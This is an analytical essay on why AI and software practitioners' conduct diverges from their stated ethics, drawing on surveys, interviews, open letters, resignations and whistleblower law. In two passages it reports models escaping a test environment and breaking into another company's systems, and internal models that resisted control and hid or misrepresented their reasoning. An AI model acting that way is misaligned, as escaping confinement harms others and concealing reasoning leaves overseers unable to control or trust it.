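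Detecting a change in conduct would require comparable evidence of what the same developers or teams did at different times, such as their test records from 2020 and 2025. The surveys by Jakesch and colleagues and by Baldwin and colleagues could not detect one because each was conducted at a single time, as were the interviews with Griffin's 40 developers, the 11 agentic AI practitioners and Malone-Gawu's nine. Vaast's repeated interviews could reveal a change in what people said they did, but could not confirm that they did it. Deng and colleagues can follow a trend across many studies, but most of these rely on interviews or surveys, and the questions and participants differ between studies.

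Most of the studies in the review also concern older systems that make predictions, such as Ines's ranking model, and the findings may not carry over to generative AI. Recent studies report that practitioners struggle to decide what a fair output would be when a system can produce so many different ones. A company that routinely compares how its ranking model treats men and women may have no agreed test for a chatbot that writes a paragraph about each applicant. If it replaces the ranking model with the chatbot, its developers could test less for bias even though they care about it just as much.

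## When do practitioners object, refuse or resign?

Resigning over a product is better evidence of a practitioner's values than calling ethics "very important" in a survey. Other people can also confirm a resignation, but they can't check the accounts of most engineers who told researchers that they had "taken action". Most objections never become public. An engineer who persuades her manager to drop a feature has little reason to tell a newspaper, so researchers have to ask practitioners about such cases.

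### What software engineers did about their concerns

In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were supposed to work on. They received 115 replies between May and August 2022, mostly from North America and Europe, and interviewed 21 respondents. Respondents had been writing code for an average of 17 years, and only one interviewee worked for a "Big Tech" company at the time.

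The engineers decided for themselves what counted as an ethical concern. Seventeen raised concerns about military uses of their work, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. Only three mentioned worsening inequality, although studies of AI practitioners often ask about fairness. Their concerns ranged from a single bug to their employer's whole business. An engineer at a payday lender thought objecting would be useless because it would mean asking the founders to shut the company down.

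| Concern | What the engineer did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An error in a crane-safety simulation | Reported it | The company investigated and traced it to data entry |
| Rounded map coordinates that could wrongly deny people insurance | Suggested a further check for borderline cases | The client refused and his manager threatened to fire him, so he quit |
| An app that tracked workers' location | Suggested tracking them only on site | His manager said it was too much work; he resigned and heard that the client had cancelled the project |
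| Facial recognition that could aid surveillance | Argued that the team had too few staff for it | The team switched to checking whether two photos show the same person |
| A rushed update to hospital software | Refused, and told his manager to discipline or fire him | Management reconsidered the update |
| Virtual-reality software that might exclude some users | Suggested a choice of skin colours and one-handed controls | The team did nothing, since "nobody asked for it" |

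The first two cases involve the same engineer, and his success depended mostly on who was listening. He presumably cared about safety and had the courage to speak up both times. A series of crane accidents had made everyone nervous about the simulations, while the insurance client told him she didn't care.

Widder and colleagues don't report how often raising a concern succeeds, and readers can't work it out from their cases because successes may be underreported. An engineer whose manager quickly fixed a problem may not remember it as an ethical concern, and one who is still angry about a defeat has more reason to answer the survey. The cases do suggest that narrow concerns are easier to resolve than objections to what the company sells.

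Some engineers refused without telling anyone. One who had to get marketing e-mails past spam filters deliberately wrote bad code, and another only pretended to finish the task. A researcher inspecting their work might have mistaken this for incompetence. Others asked for a transfer, which changed what they worked on but not necessarily what the company built. A contractor who turned down a job learned that the company had hired someone else, and he thought it would have been more ethical to take the contract and do the work badly. One consultant, however, believed his departure had probably doomed a project because nobody else on it could write software well enough.

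Engineers who could afford to lose their jobs found it easier to act. One no longer needed his salary because he had received life insurance money when his father died. Others mentioned savings, parents who would take them in, or having no children to support. An engineer on a US H-1B visa, which depends on having an employer, must leave the country if they lose their job and cannot quickly find another. Senior engineers could ask for a different project more easily than junior ones. Friendly workplaces did not always help, since some people found it harder to confront a boss they liked.

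A count of resignations measures engineers' freedom to quit as well as their convictions. If two developers object equally strongly to a surveillance tool, the one with a year's savings is more likely to resign.

Regret seems to be much more common than resignation. IT Brew (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers, analysed by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at the company where they still worked. Seventy-four per cent said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens. Some of them may think such a tool is justified, in which case building it would not go against their values.

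### Why two AI practitioners quit

*An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) reports on three online workshops, each three hours long, held in June and July 2021 with 19 people who worked with AI. Participants described their most important professional value and an occasion when it had mattered, then discussed an invented case about whether a social media company should make its money from advertising.

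Two participants had left jobs over ethics. One, early in their career, liked the work and colleagues but thought the company was profiting from customers who did not understand what they were buying. The company was also cutting corners, and the participant felt forced to rush out poor products. The other told an employer that it was relying on flawed research and suggested improvements for about six months before giving up.

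Many of the others also disliked having to put speed before quality. One said the pressure was worst for junior developers, whom employers expect to do the work and stay out of its politics. Several participants judged their own conduct, or their company's, mainly by whether it was legal.

Two of the 19 participants in Ryan and colleagues' study quit, but the participants were personal contacts of people on a research project, so this is not an estimate of how many AI practitioners resign. The researchers conclude that more ethics training might make practitioners more willing and able to act on their values. It is not clear that training would have helped the two who quit, since both had seen the problem clearly. The researchers also propose an independent ombudsman to whom employees could complain, which fits those two cases better.

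### Open letters from 2018 to 2025

In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, objecting to Project Maven, Google's work on AI for the Pentagon to use with drones. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so roughly one in 28 signed. Google did not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025.

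A second letter, also signed by about 3,000 Google employees, as well as about 4,000 people outside the company, failed. It protested against the 2020 departure of Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. The number of employee signatures can't explain why only the first letter succeeded. Those who signed the first wanted Google to give up a contract, while those who signed the second objected to something that had already happened, and satisfying them would have required managers to admit that they had treated a colleague badly. Ryan and colleagues also suspect that Google might not have backed down over Maven without press coverage.

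In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies not to retaliate against people who raised concerns about risk, and not to use contracts to silence criticism. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they said broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking outside their companies. Most of the signatories had already left, so comparing their number with the size of a workforce would mean little. The four current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously.

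One of the former employees was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of human-level AI. The letter did not cause OpenAI to release former employees from such agreements, because the company had said it would do so shortly before the letter, after journalists reported on them.

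In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a court to consider their arguments against the company's plan to end its nonprofit parent's control. OpenAI announced the next month that the nonprofit would stay in control, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware had also been pressing the company, so it is hard to tell how much the former employees achieved.

### Letters and resignations in 2026

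At least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week in February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, published a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". The four left for different reasons, so their departures were not a joint protest with a demand that a company could meet.

The largest letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. It does not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger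 Simon Willison gives a later total of 1,324 signatures.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes Andrew Trask's early count of the signatures, which used LinkedIn to estimate how many people each company employed.

| Company | Signatures | Estimated workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

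The Google figure is probably too high. The signers include people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, but Google employs far more than 10,000 people.

The share of Anthropic's employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" is nearly three times the share of Alphabet's employees who signed the Maven letter, but signing the Maven letter took much more courage because it meant opposing management. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of either company who signed were therefore mostly agreeing with their management. The companies' endorsements were the letter's clearest immediate result, although its request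 was to the government.

One of the Anthropic employees who signed was a researcher called Jacob Coxon. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he resigned six weeks later, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly. Employees had to stay for six months before they owned any of their shares, and he left after four, as he explained in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). His post announcing the decision had more than 115 million views, and the attention may help him later. Still, he gave up something valuable to leave when he did, so his resignation is much better evidence of his convictions than his signature was.

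Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told her they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

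An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

"Many" could mean 50 people or 5,000. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are a tiny fraction of the roughly 16,000 people the companies employed in July, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. The employees' doubts also don't by themselves amount to a gap between belief and conduct. Someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may not have acted against her beliefs if her company hasn't released it. She would be acting against them if she helped to release it anyway.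 An employee who thinks the company should stop training such models but keeps training them is harder to defend.

### What a signature count leaves out

The 90 per cent of Anthropic employees who did not sign "Pacing the Frontier" may be just as worried as those who did. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, publicly agreed with Coxon that people there believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger can't speak for the whole company, but the low number of signatures is weak evidence that he is wrong, because some employees might not have seen the letter in its first days and others may have wanted a stronger one.

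Fear also keeps some practitioners from objecting. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list, saved on the day it appeared, with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them (24 per cent) anonymous. The anonymous signers may have had other reasons for hiding their names, such as avoiding attention online. But if nearly a quarter of signers hid their names on a letter with this much support from management, fear would presumably deter many more people from signing a letter that attacked management. Confidentiality agreements matter more when employees want to publish evidence. An employee can sign a general statement about the pace of AI without revealing a secret, but she may break her contract if she describes a test result that frightened her.

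Signature counts can also overstate employees' willingness to make sacrifices. For example, 100 people might sign a letter that their chief executive supports, when only 40 of them would sign if they risked losing a promotion and only five would resign. Readers can't tell either of those smaller numbers from the signature count.

The signers disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately slowing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred planning to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools themselves before the government stepped in. Counting the signers together with people who want an international ban gives a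 large total, but that total doesn't measure how many would support any particular policy.

### Is staying on a failure to act?

Coxon and Hubinger both believe that AI could kill everyone, yet one left Anthropic and the other stayed. Whether someone with that belief resigns also depends on what they think will happen if they leave.

Critics can accuse practitioners who stay of complicity. A skilled engineer helps the company build more powerful models whatever she thinks of them, and her salary gives her a reason not to question the work too closely. Andrew Duca, who runs a tax software company, told IT Brew that if you earn seven figures, you will "turn your head to a lot of things". This was an opinion about developers in general, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of arguments for staying from people whom staying makes rich.

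Some people stay to influence the company, and this can work. In one of Widder and colleagues' cases, the engineer who refused to rush out the hospital update made his managers reconsider, which he could not have done after resigning. But one of their interviewees warned that anyone who wants to reach a position of power has to compromise their ideals heavily on the way. That may include approving several dangerous releases before having the power to stop one.

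Others think they do more good by staying, even if they never change a decision. A common argument at Anthropic is that somebody will build very powerful AI and no rival would do it as responsibly. A safety researcher may also hope to discover something that every company can use. If she sincerely believes that staying does more good, her conduct matches her beliefs, but she could still be complicit if she is wrong.

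The argument for staying because rivals are more reckless can excuse one broken promise after another, since there will nearly always be a more reckless company. An employee can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave, such as the release of a model that failed a particular safety test, and telling a friend. If the company releases the model and she stays, her friend has better evidence of a gap between her stated values and her actions than any survey could provide. Without such a commitment, outsiders usually can't distinguish a sincere judgment from a comfortable excuse, and staying isn't proof of either.

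Leaving does less good if the company can easily replace a practitioner, but this should also weaken the case for staying. If someone equally careful would take her job, her choice makes little difference to the company. It matters most when she would be hard to replace.

### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity. An AI company can take a serious risk without breaking the law, so employees who report that risk may not be protected. The "right to warn" letter gave this as a reason for more protection.

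A California law, SB 53, has partly filled the gap since January 2026. It protects employees of companies that develop the most advanced models, but only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report breaches of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them, and the largest developers must provide a way to report anonymously inside the company.

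SB 53 protects employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with the power to investigate. It does not protect an employee who goes straight to a journalist or posts on social media.

The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. They protect a wider range of people, including contractors and job applicants, and sometimes people who go public, for example after the authorities have failed to act. But they too apply only to suspected breaches of the law.

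Neither law would have done much to protect the engineer who objected to the rounded map coordinates. He worked for a consulting firm, not a leading AI developer, and wrongly refusing people flood insurance would not have met California's definition of a catastrophe. Unless the rounding broke some other law, his manager could probably have fired him as threatened.

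## Why do people who hold these values not act on them?

Practice can fall short of values for different reasons, and a company that chose the wrong remedy could spend a lot of money without changing much. An ethics course would not have helped the engineer who objected to the rounded map coordinates, because he already knew what was wrong and suggested a fix. It might well have helped the Finnish developers who had never considered how people might misuse their software.

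The table sets out five common explanations. Each makes a different prediction, so evidence can in principle tell them apart.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill or methods | People who get training or a usable tool act more often, even if nothing else about their job changes | Courses, tools and clearer guidance |
| Lack of authority | People find problems and propose fixes, but someone else turns them down | Power to delay or block a release |
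| Incentives to ship | Teams do ethics work when it is cheap or helps them meet a target, and drop it near a deadline | Different targets, or legal penalties |
| Responsibility passed to others | People recognise a harm but expect someone else to deal with it | A named person who must answer for it |
| Moral disengagement | People who readily accept excuses behave worse than colleagues in the same position | Making the harm, and their own part in it, harder to ignore |

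More than one explanation can apply to the same person. The table omits Cech's three beliefs about engineering because, if she is right, they weaken the values themselves.

### Would better skills and tools be enough?

*From What to How* (2019), a review of publicly available AI ethics tools, found that researchers had put far more effort into some parts of the problem than others. It also suggested that practically minded developers were unlikely to adopt the tools while the commercial benefit was unclear, and that the first company to take a fully ethical approach might put itself at a disadvantage.

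Developers still lack good methods for some ethical problems. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies in the United States. Many found academic research on fairness hard to use because much of it assumes that a company knows its users' race or sex, which theirs often didn't. Some grouped users by language, region or postcode instead. One team devised a simple measure of how much individual users' experiences differed.

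Having a method did not guarantee that anyone would use the results. One interviewee's team had built a fairness measure into the system their company used to test product changes, but the interviewee said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another." Engineers could see the measure, so its limited effect suggests that a lack of tools was not the main obstacle.

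*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested several explanations against each other in an experiment. About 400 AI engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's performance in maths. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of AI ethics and technical knowledge of it. They checked 8.2 million predictions against the actual maths performance of 20,000 people.

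Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. But only part of the benefit of better data came from the data itself. About a third came from the engineers, who worked harder and responded more to incentives when they had better data.

An engineer's effort therefore depends partly on the data she has. If she thinks the data are hopeless, she may decide that more work on the model is pointless, and an observer might mistake this for a lack of concern. Better data would be the obvious remedy, but a developer usually can't get it without a budget. The result is about bias in predictions, though, so it doesn't show which engineers fell short of their own values.

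Training can still help people with decisions they find confusing. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes a programme that teaches people to work through conflicts between ethical requirements. For example, detailed logs make a system more accountable but can put users' privacy at risk. A developer who has practised such cases should be able to explain the choice to her manager more clearly, but the manager can still reject it.

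### Launch dates, targets and reorganisations

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics in 2022. Their evidence about what happened inside the companies comes from the interviews, because they did not watch product teams at work.

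The ethics workers said that product teams mostly welcomed them. One, whom the researchers call Kate, said colleagues told her they were happy to help. A survey of these teams would probably have found plenty of support for ethics. But when ethics work threatened to delay a launch, colleagues like these said they had no time for it.

Teams often consulted the ethics workers only after training a model. By then, advice that might have taken a day to follow at the planning stage could mean collecting new data and missing the release date. The ethics workers had more success when teams came to them early, which fits the explanation from incentives because similar advice was less disruptive to follow at that stage.

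Companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users. James, an intern at a company that made its money from users' engagement, had to look for proof that ignoring harm on its platform would cost more than slowing users down to prevent it. He never saw such proof while he was there. Without it, the company kept favouring features that increased engagement, so the burden of proof fell entirely on people worried about harm.

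Frequent reorganisations made it even harder for ethics workers to act on their values. They had little formal power and depended on knowing who would listen to them, so a reorganisation could undo months of work. James, for example, had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had already tried.

All this left ethics to individuals, who took personal risks when they raised a problem. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to be the one who had to blow the whistle if something went wrong near a launch, and he had no protection. Several interviewees thought people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. Ayesha, a black woman, said the people most committed to the work had often experienced discrimination themselves.

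Ali and colleagues describe technology companies' commitments to ethics as decoupled from their daily work. Siva, a director at a large technology company, told them he had never needed to consult its fairness team, though academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. They also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. A team that product managers have never heard of is unlikely to influence many products, although six people can't represent an industry and some of their companies may have had no such team.

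The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on the subject, describes an organisation as a collection of groups with different incentives. The people who write a company's principles may sincerely believe in them, while those who build its products are accountable to someone else.

The interviews are less useful for comparing explanations because Ali and colleagues told participants that they were interested in organisational barriers, so it is not surprising that participants described them. An ethics worker who failed to persuade engineers because she didn't understand their model might sincerely blame the launch date. But the researchers also cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80 per cent said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. These auditors had enough skill to find something worth changing, at least in their own view.

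### Is competition to blame?

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) examined governance documents, public statements and reports about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and concluded that competition can weaken ethical oversight even when the formal structures remain. For example, a review board might still meet but have two days instead of two weeks to assess a product.

It is plausible that competition weakened oversight at the four companies, but comparing them can't show this because all four face intense competition. That would require a similar company that faces less of it. Public documents also reveal little about reviews that quietly succeeded.

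Cools (2025), in *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, interviewed 22 experts about how the BBC applied its principles of transparency and explainability, and found a gap between principles and practice there too. The BBC is a public broadcaster, so the pursuit of profit can't be the whole explanation. Pressure to deliver still might be, since public organisations also have deadlines and limited budgets.

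AI coding tools may be adding to the pressure to deliver features quickly. A software professional in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) reported that management expected features "way faster because 'we have AI now'". A team that saves ten hours a week with such a tool could spend them testing for bias, unless its manager has already promised customers more features.

### When ethics work does change products

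Ahlawat and colleagues provide better evidence about incentives because their interviewees described successes as well as failures. They interviewed engineers, researchers and product managers between February and July 2023. Five of the interviewees' companies mainly served businesses and three were social media companies.

| Situation | What tended to happen |
|---|---|
| The law required a change, or soon might | Product teams were most willing to act, and a lawyer's objection could override an executive's |
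| A change would also improve the product for many users | Ethics workers could often persuade the product team |
| A scandal, an election or public unrest had raised the stakes | Ethics workers temporarily had more control over the product |
| There was no legal risk, and a change would hurt the product's goals | Ethics work rarely went ahead |

A product manager who worked on fairness said that in one situation there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today." Another interviewee, an engineer, wanted to promote better local content to encourage people to take part in civic life, but the product team resisted because this content was too small a share of the total to affect its main targets.

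This pattern counts against lack of skill as the main explanation at these companies, because ethics workers don't become much more skilled just before an election and less skilled afterwards. It also shows that their authority depends partly on incentives, since companies gave them more control when a mistake would be embarrassing or expensive. However, the evidence comes from the ethics workers' own accounts, and they may remember a dramatic crisis better than a routine success.

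A formal review process helped, but it did not settle who made the final decision. At companies with established processes, product teams expected an ethics review before release, much as they expected a security review, so they had to think about possible harms in advance. Reviewers could require essential changes before launch and leave others for a later version. Yet one scientist at such a company had three months to work on a major product before its release, and heard from colleagues that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

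The same scientist's team wanted to restrict some sensitive uses of a generative AI product. The product team refused because it considered the feature an important selling point, but it accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. A researcher who counted only refusals, or checked only whether an ethics review had taken place, would miss part of this outcome.

Some ethics workers did not want the final say. One scientist disliked seeing product teams compromise on ethics for speed, but still thought product managers should decide because they also had to consider cost and usefulness. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it means that giving ethics teams a veto would not help much if their members felt they should not use it.

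Appealing to the law or to product quality also narrows what ethics workers can achieve, which is why Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics". Some interviewees had moved to legal compliance and had less time to work on explaining systems to users or giving users more control. A rule can thus lead a company to do more ethics work on a narrower range of problems. The interviewees still hoped for more regulation, as did those in Ali and colleagues' study. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief based on that study, recommends rules that would give leaders a reason to put ethics first and protect workers who raise problems.

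### Does more control over their work make developers more responsible?

If lack of authority is the problem, developers with more control over their work should behave more responsibly. A survey of 97 computer scientists in the United States partly tested this by measuring job autonomy (their influence over their tasks, pace and methods) and how strongly they felt responsible for AI's effects on society. Autonomy explained 21 per cent of the variation in felt responsibility, according to *Understanding AI Developers' Decision Making in Design*, a summary by OwnYourAI, a firm that sells AI consulting.

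If autonomy was the only predictor, its correlation with feeling responsible was about .46, which is substantial for a survey of this kind. But this doesn't show that autonomy makes people feel responsible. Conscientious developers may earn more freedom from their managers, or people who like their jobs may give higher ratings on both sets of questions.

Survey respondents also had to choose between fairness and accuracy in a hypothetical case, where a system that recommended science and technology courses would be more accurate if it used gender as an input. Developers with more autonomy were more likely to favour accuracy, although they also tended to feel a stronger sense of responsibility.

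Some developers thought that accuracy itself benefited society, so they were not necessarily ignoring their values. People can reasonably disagree about whether using gender to recommend courses is unfair. A system that recommends physics to fewer women because fewer women have taken it may be accurate about the past and still discourage women who would have enjoyed the subject. More freedom lets developers act on whichever view they hold, so OwnYourAI recommends that companies combine autonomy with clear guidelines and an early discussion of what fairness means.

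The "uncertainty mindset" in the survey was people's general attitude to uncertainty, including whether they saw it as a threat or an opportunity. Those who saw it as helpful said they were more comfortable with both technical and social uncertainties. That comfort might make a developer more willing to investigate a possible bias before she knows how to fix it. But the survey measured comfort rather than behavior, and a developer who is comfortable not knowing whether a model is fair could release it anyway.

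### Sharing responsibility or making excuses

When AI development is divided among companies, it is easy to leave ethics to someone else. One company may collect the data, another train the model and a third sell the product. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices*, a review of earlier research, lists this division of work as one of four common barriers to responsible AI, along with the belief that technology is neutral, lack of power to act and organisational culture. Even within one company, responsibility is often "widely shared but rarely owned", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*.

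Some product teams in Ali and colleagues' study tried to hand all the ethics work to the ethics staff. This was impractical because only the product teams understood the models. If each group waits for the other, the work doesn't get done, even though both groups want it done.

Naming someone responsible should solve much of the problem if people are confused about whose job it is, but people who are using the division of work as an excuse are likely to find another one. Bandura counts shifting responsibility as a form of moral disengagement, so the two explanations overlap, and researchers often can't tell from an interview which one applies. For example, Ines could truthfully say that the client makes the final hiring decision and still be using that as an excuse.

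Deadlines can produce the same behaviour even when people make no excuses for it. Frimpong discusses "ethical fading", in which people concentrate so much on other goals that they stop noticing the moral side of a decision. An engineer trying to fix 40 bugs by Friday may not think about bias at all. Making the harm more vivid would help with both fading and moral disengagement, so even if this worked, it might not show which was the cause.

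To test properly whether moral disengagement explains this gap, researchers would have to measure how readily developers accept excuses, then compare the behavior of developers who have the same authority, deadlines and knowledge. Without that comparison, a developer's excuse for skipping a test is weak evidence that the excuse caused her to skip it, because she may have thought of the excuse afterwards.

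### Is "gap" the wrong word?

Some researchers think it is misleading to ask why people's work departs from their values, because people may not have settled values before they begin that work.

For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people from law enforcement, business, research and survivor support who were involved in AI systems for fighting human trafficking. Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose this field because its members broadly share a commitment to tackling exploitation, which makes it harder to attribute their differences to some of them not caring.

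Despite this shared purpose, participants disagreed about what it required. One participant, N, worked for an organisation with a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation. N saw a digital trail as a danger to victims and assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot had no user accounts, did not collect IP addresses (which can help to identify a device), and had a button for leaving quickly. Another, E, searched the dark web and other sources for evidence of trafficking. E wanted to combine as much data as possible to find victims, and said that people involved in exploitation had no right to privacy.

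Their jobs explain only part of this disagreement. K also built tools for the police, yet thought that identifying individuals was much riskier than looking for general patterns. K accepted that limits on such tools would make investigations harder, but thought that protecting human rights justified this. K had also worked in universities, which Do-Ngoc and Carmel think may have made K more aware of other ways to see the problem.

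They argue that people work out what their principles mean as they deal with particular data, users and technical problems. B's team, for instance, had to decide whether a tool for identifying exploited workers should collect their photographs. Frontline staff wanted the photographs to help distinguish workers with similar names, but the team decided the risk to workers was too great. Both sides could appeal to the principle of protecting workers, so it did not settle the question in advance.

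Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, reached a similar conclusion from fieldwork in three startups that were developing their principles and practices. They object that the image of bridging a gap suggests that principles and practice are separate, that one leads to the other, and that neither changes. In the startups, people revised both together.

This objection identifies a mistake that researchers can make. Someone who assumed that valuing privacy means doing what N does might accuse E of failing to live up to a shared value. But E acted on a different view of when privacy matters, so E's conduct matched E's beliefs on this point. People who think E's view is wrong should criticise the view itself.

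But some commitments are definite enough for people to break them. G, a researcher at an international organisation, said of the organisation's information about trafficking victims, "we don't share that information with law enforcement". If G's unit sent a victim's file to the police, it would clearly break that commitment, whatever one's theory of how values develop. N's commitment not to collect IP addresses is just as easy to check, because an engineer can look at what the system stores.

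A general commitment to fairness is much less definite. When an interviewee in Ali and colleagues' study recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked him, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" There was often no clear answer. Suppose a model performs 82 per cent as well for women as for men. Until somebody decides what level is acceptable and why, an observer can't simply say that the engineers have broken their commitment.

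Even a vague commitment can rule some things out. Ines's company promised to treat job applicants fairly but never checked its model by any measure of fairness. People could disagree about which measure it should have used, but it would be hard to interpret the promise in a way that made using none acceptable.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews also include people who knew what they ought to do but could not do it. D concluded that developers of a tool for detecting forced labour should spend time with the people it would affect, but D's fellowship did not provide the money or contacts to do this. C wished that a project analysing companies' statements on modern slavery had involved survivors more. "Gap" seems a good word for these cases. Do-Ngoc and Carmel are more persuasive when they argue against the idea of a single gap with a single cause. They distinguish failing to notice a concern,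 giving it too little weight, being unable to act on it, and losing it when the system is built or used. The last adds to Rest's model of moral behaviour, because a developer can do everything right and her safeguards can still disappear after she leaves.

Their evidence consists of 14 people's accounts, and they did not interview survivors or observe anyone building a system. This evidence can't show how often people change their values because they have honestly learned something, and how often they do it to suit what they have already done. For example, a company that misses its own fairness target could lower the target and say that it now understands fairness better.

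The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* says that people always narrow a broad principle when they act on it. It suggests judging such changes by whether people can reverse them and whether they respond to complaints from outsiders. For example, the company's claim to have learned something is more believable if it reconsiders its target when rejected applicants complain than if it ignores them.

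### What the evidence can and can't separate

The evidence most clearly suggests that training and tools alone would not be enough. At companies with ethics specialists, people often found problems and proposed solutions that product teams rejected or postponed. Lack of skill probably explains more of the inaction at companies without such specialists, where developers may never have tested a model for bias.

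Authority and incentives are much harder to separate because the same person usually has both. The product manager who can overrule an ethics worker also has to meet the launch date. To learn which matters more, a company could give ethics staff the power to delay a release on some randomly chosen products, without changing anyone's targets. On other products, it could reward managers for fixing problems without changing who can delay a release. If fixes increased only in the second group, incentives would be the better explanation. If they increased in both, the company would learn that either remedy helps.

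Strong incentives are also difficult to distinguish from weak values. Suppose two developers each skip a bias test. Running it would have taken the first an extra hour, but would have made the second miss a deadline and lose her job. If both knew how to run the test and were free to do so, the first probably cares little about fairness, whatever she said in a survey, but the second may care a great deal. Researchers who record only that both skipped the test can't distinguish these cases, so they also need to ask what each developer would have lost by running it.
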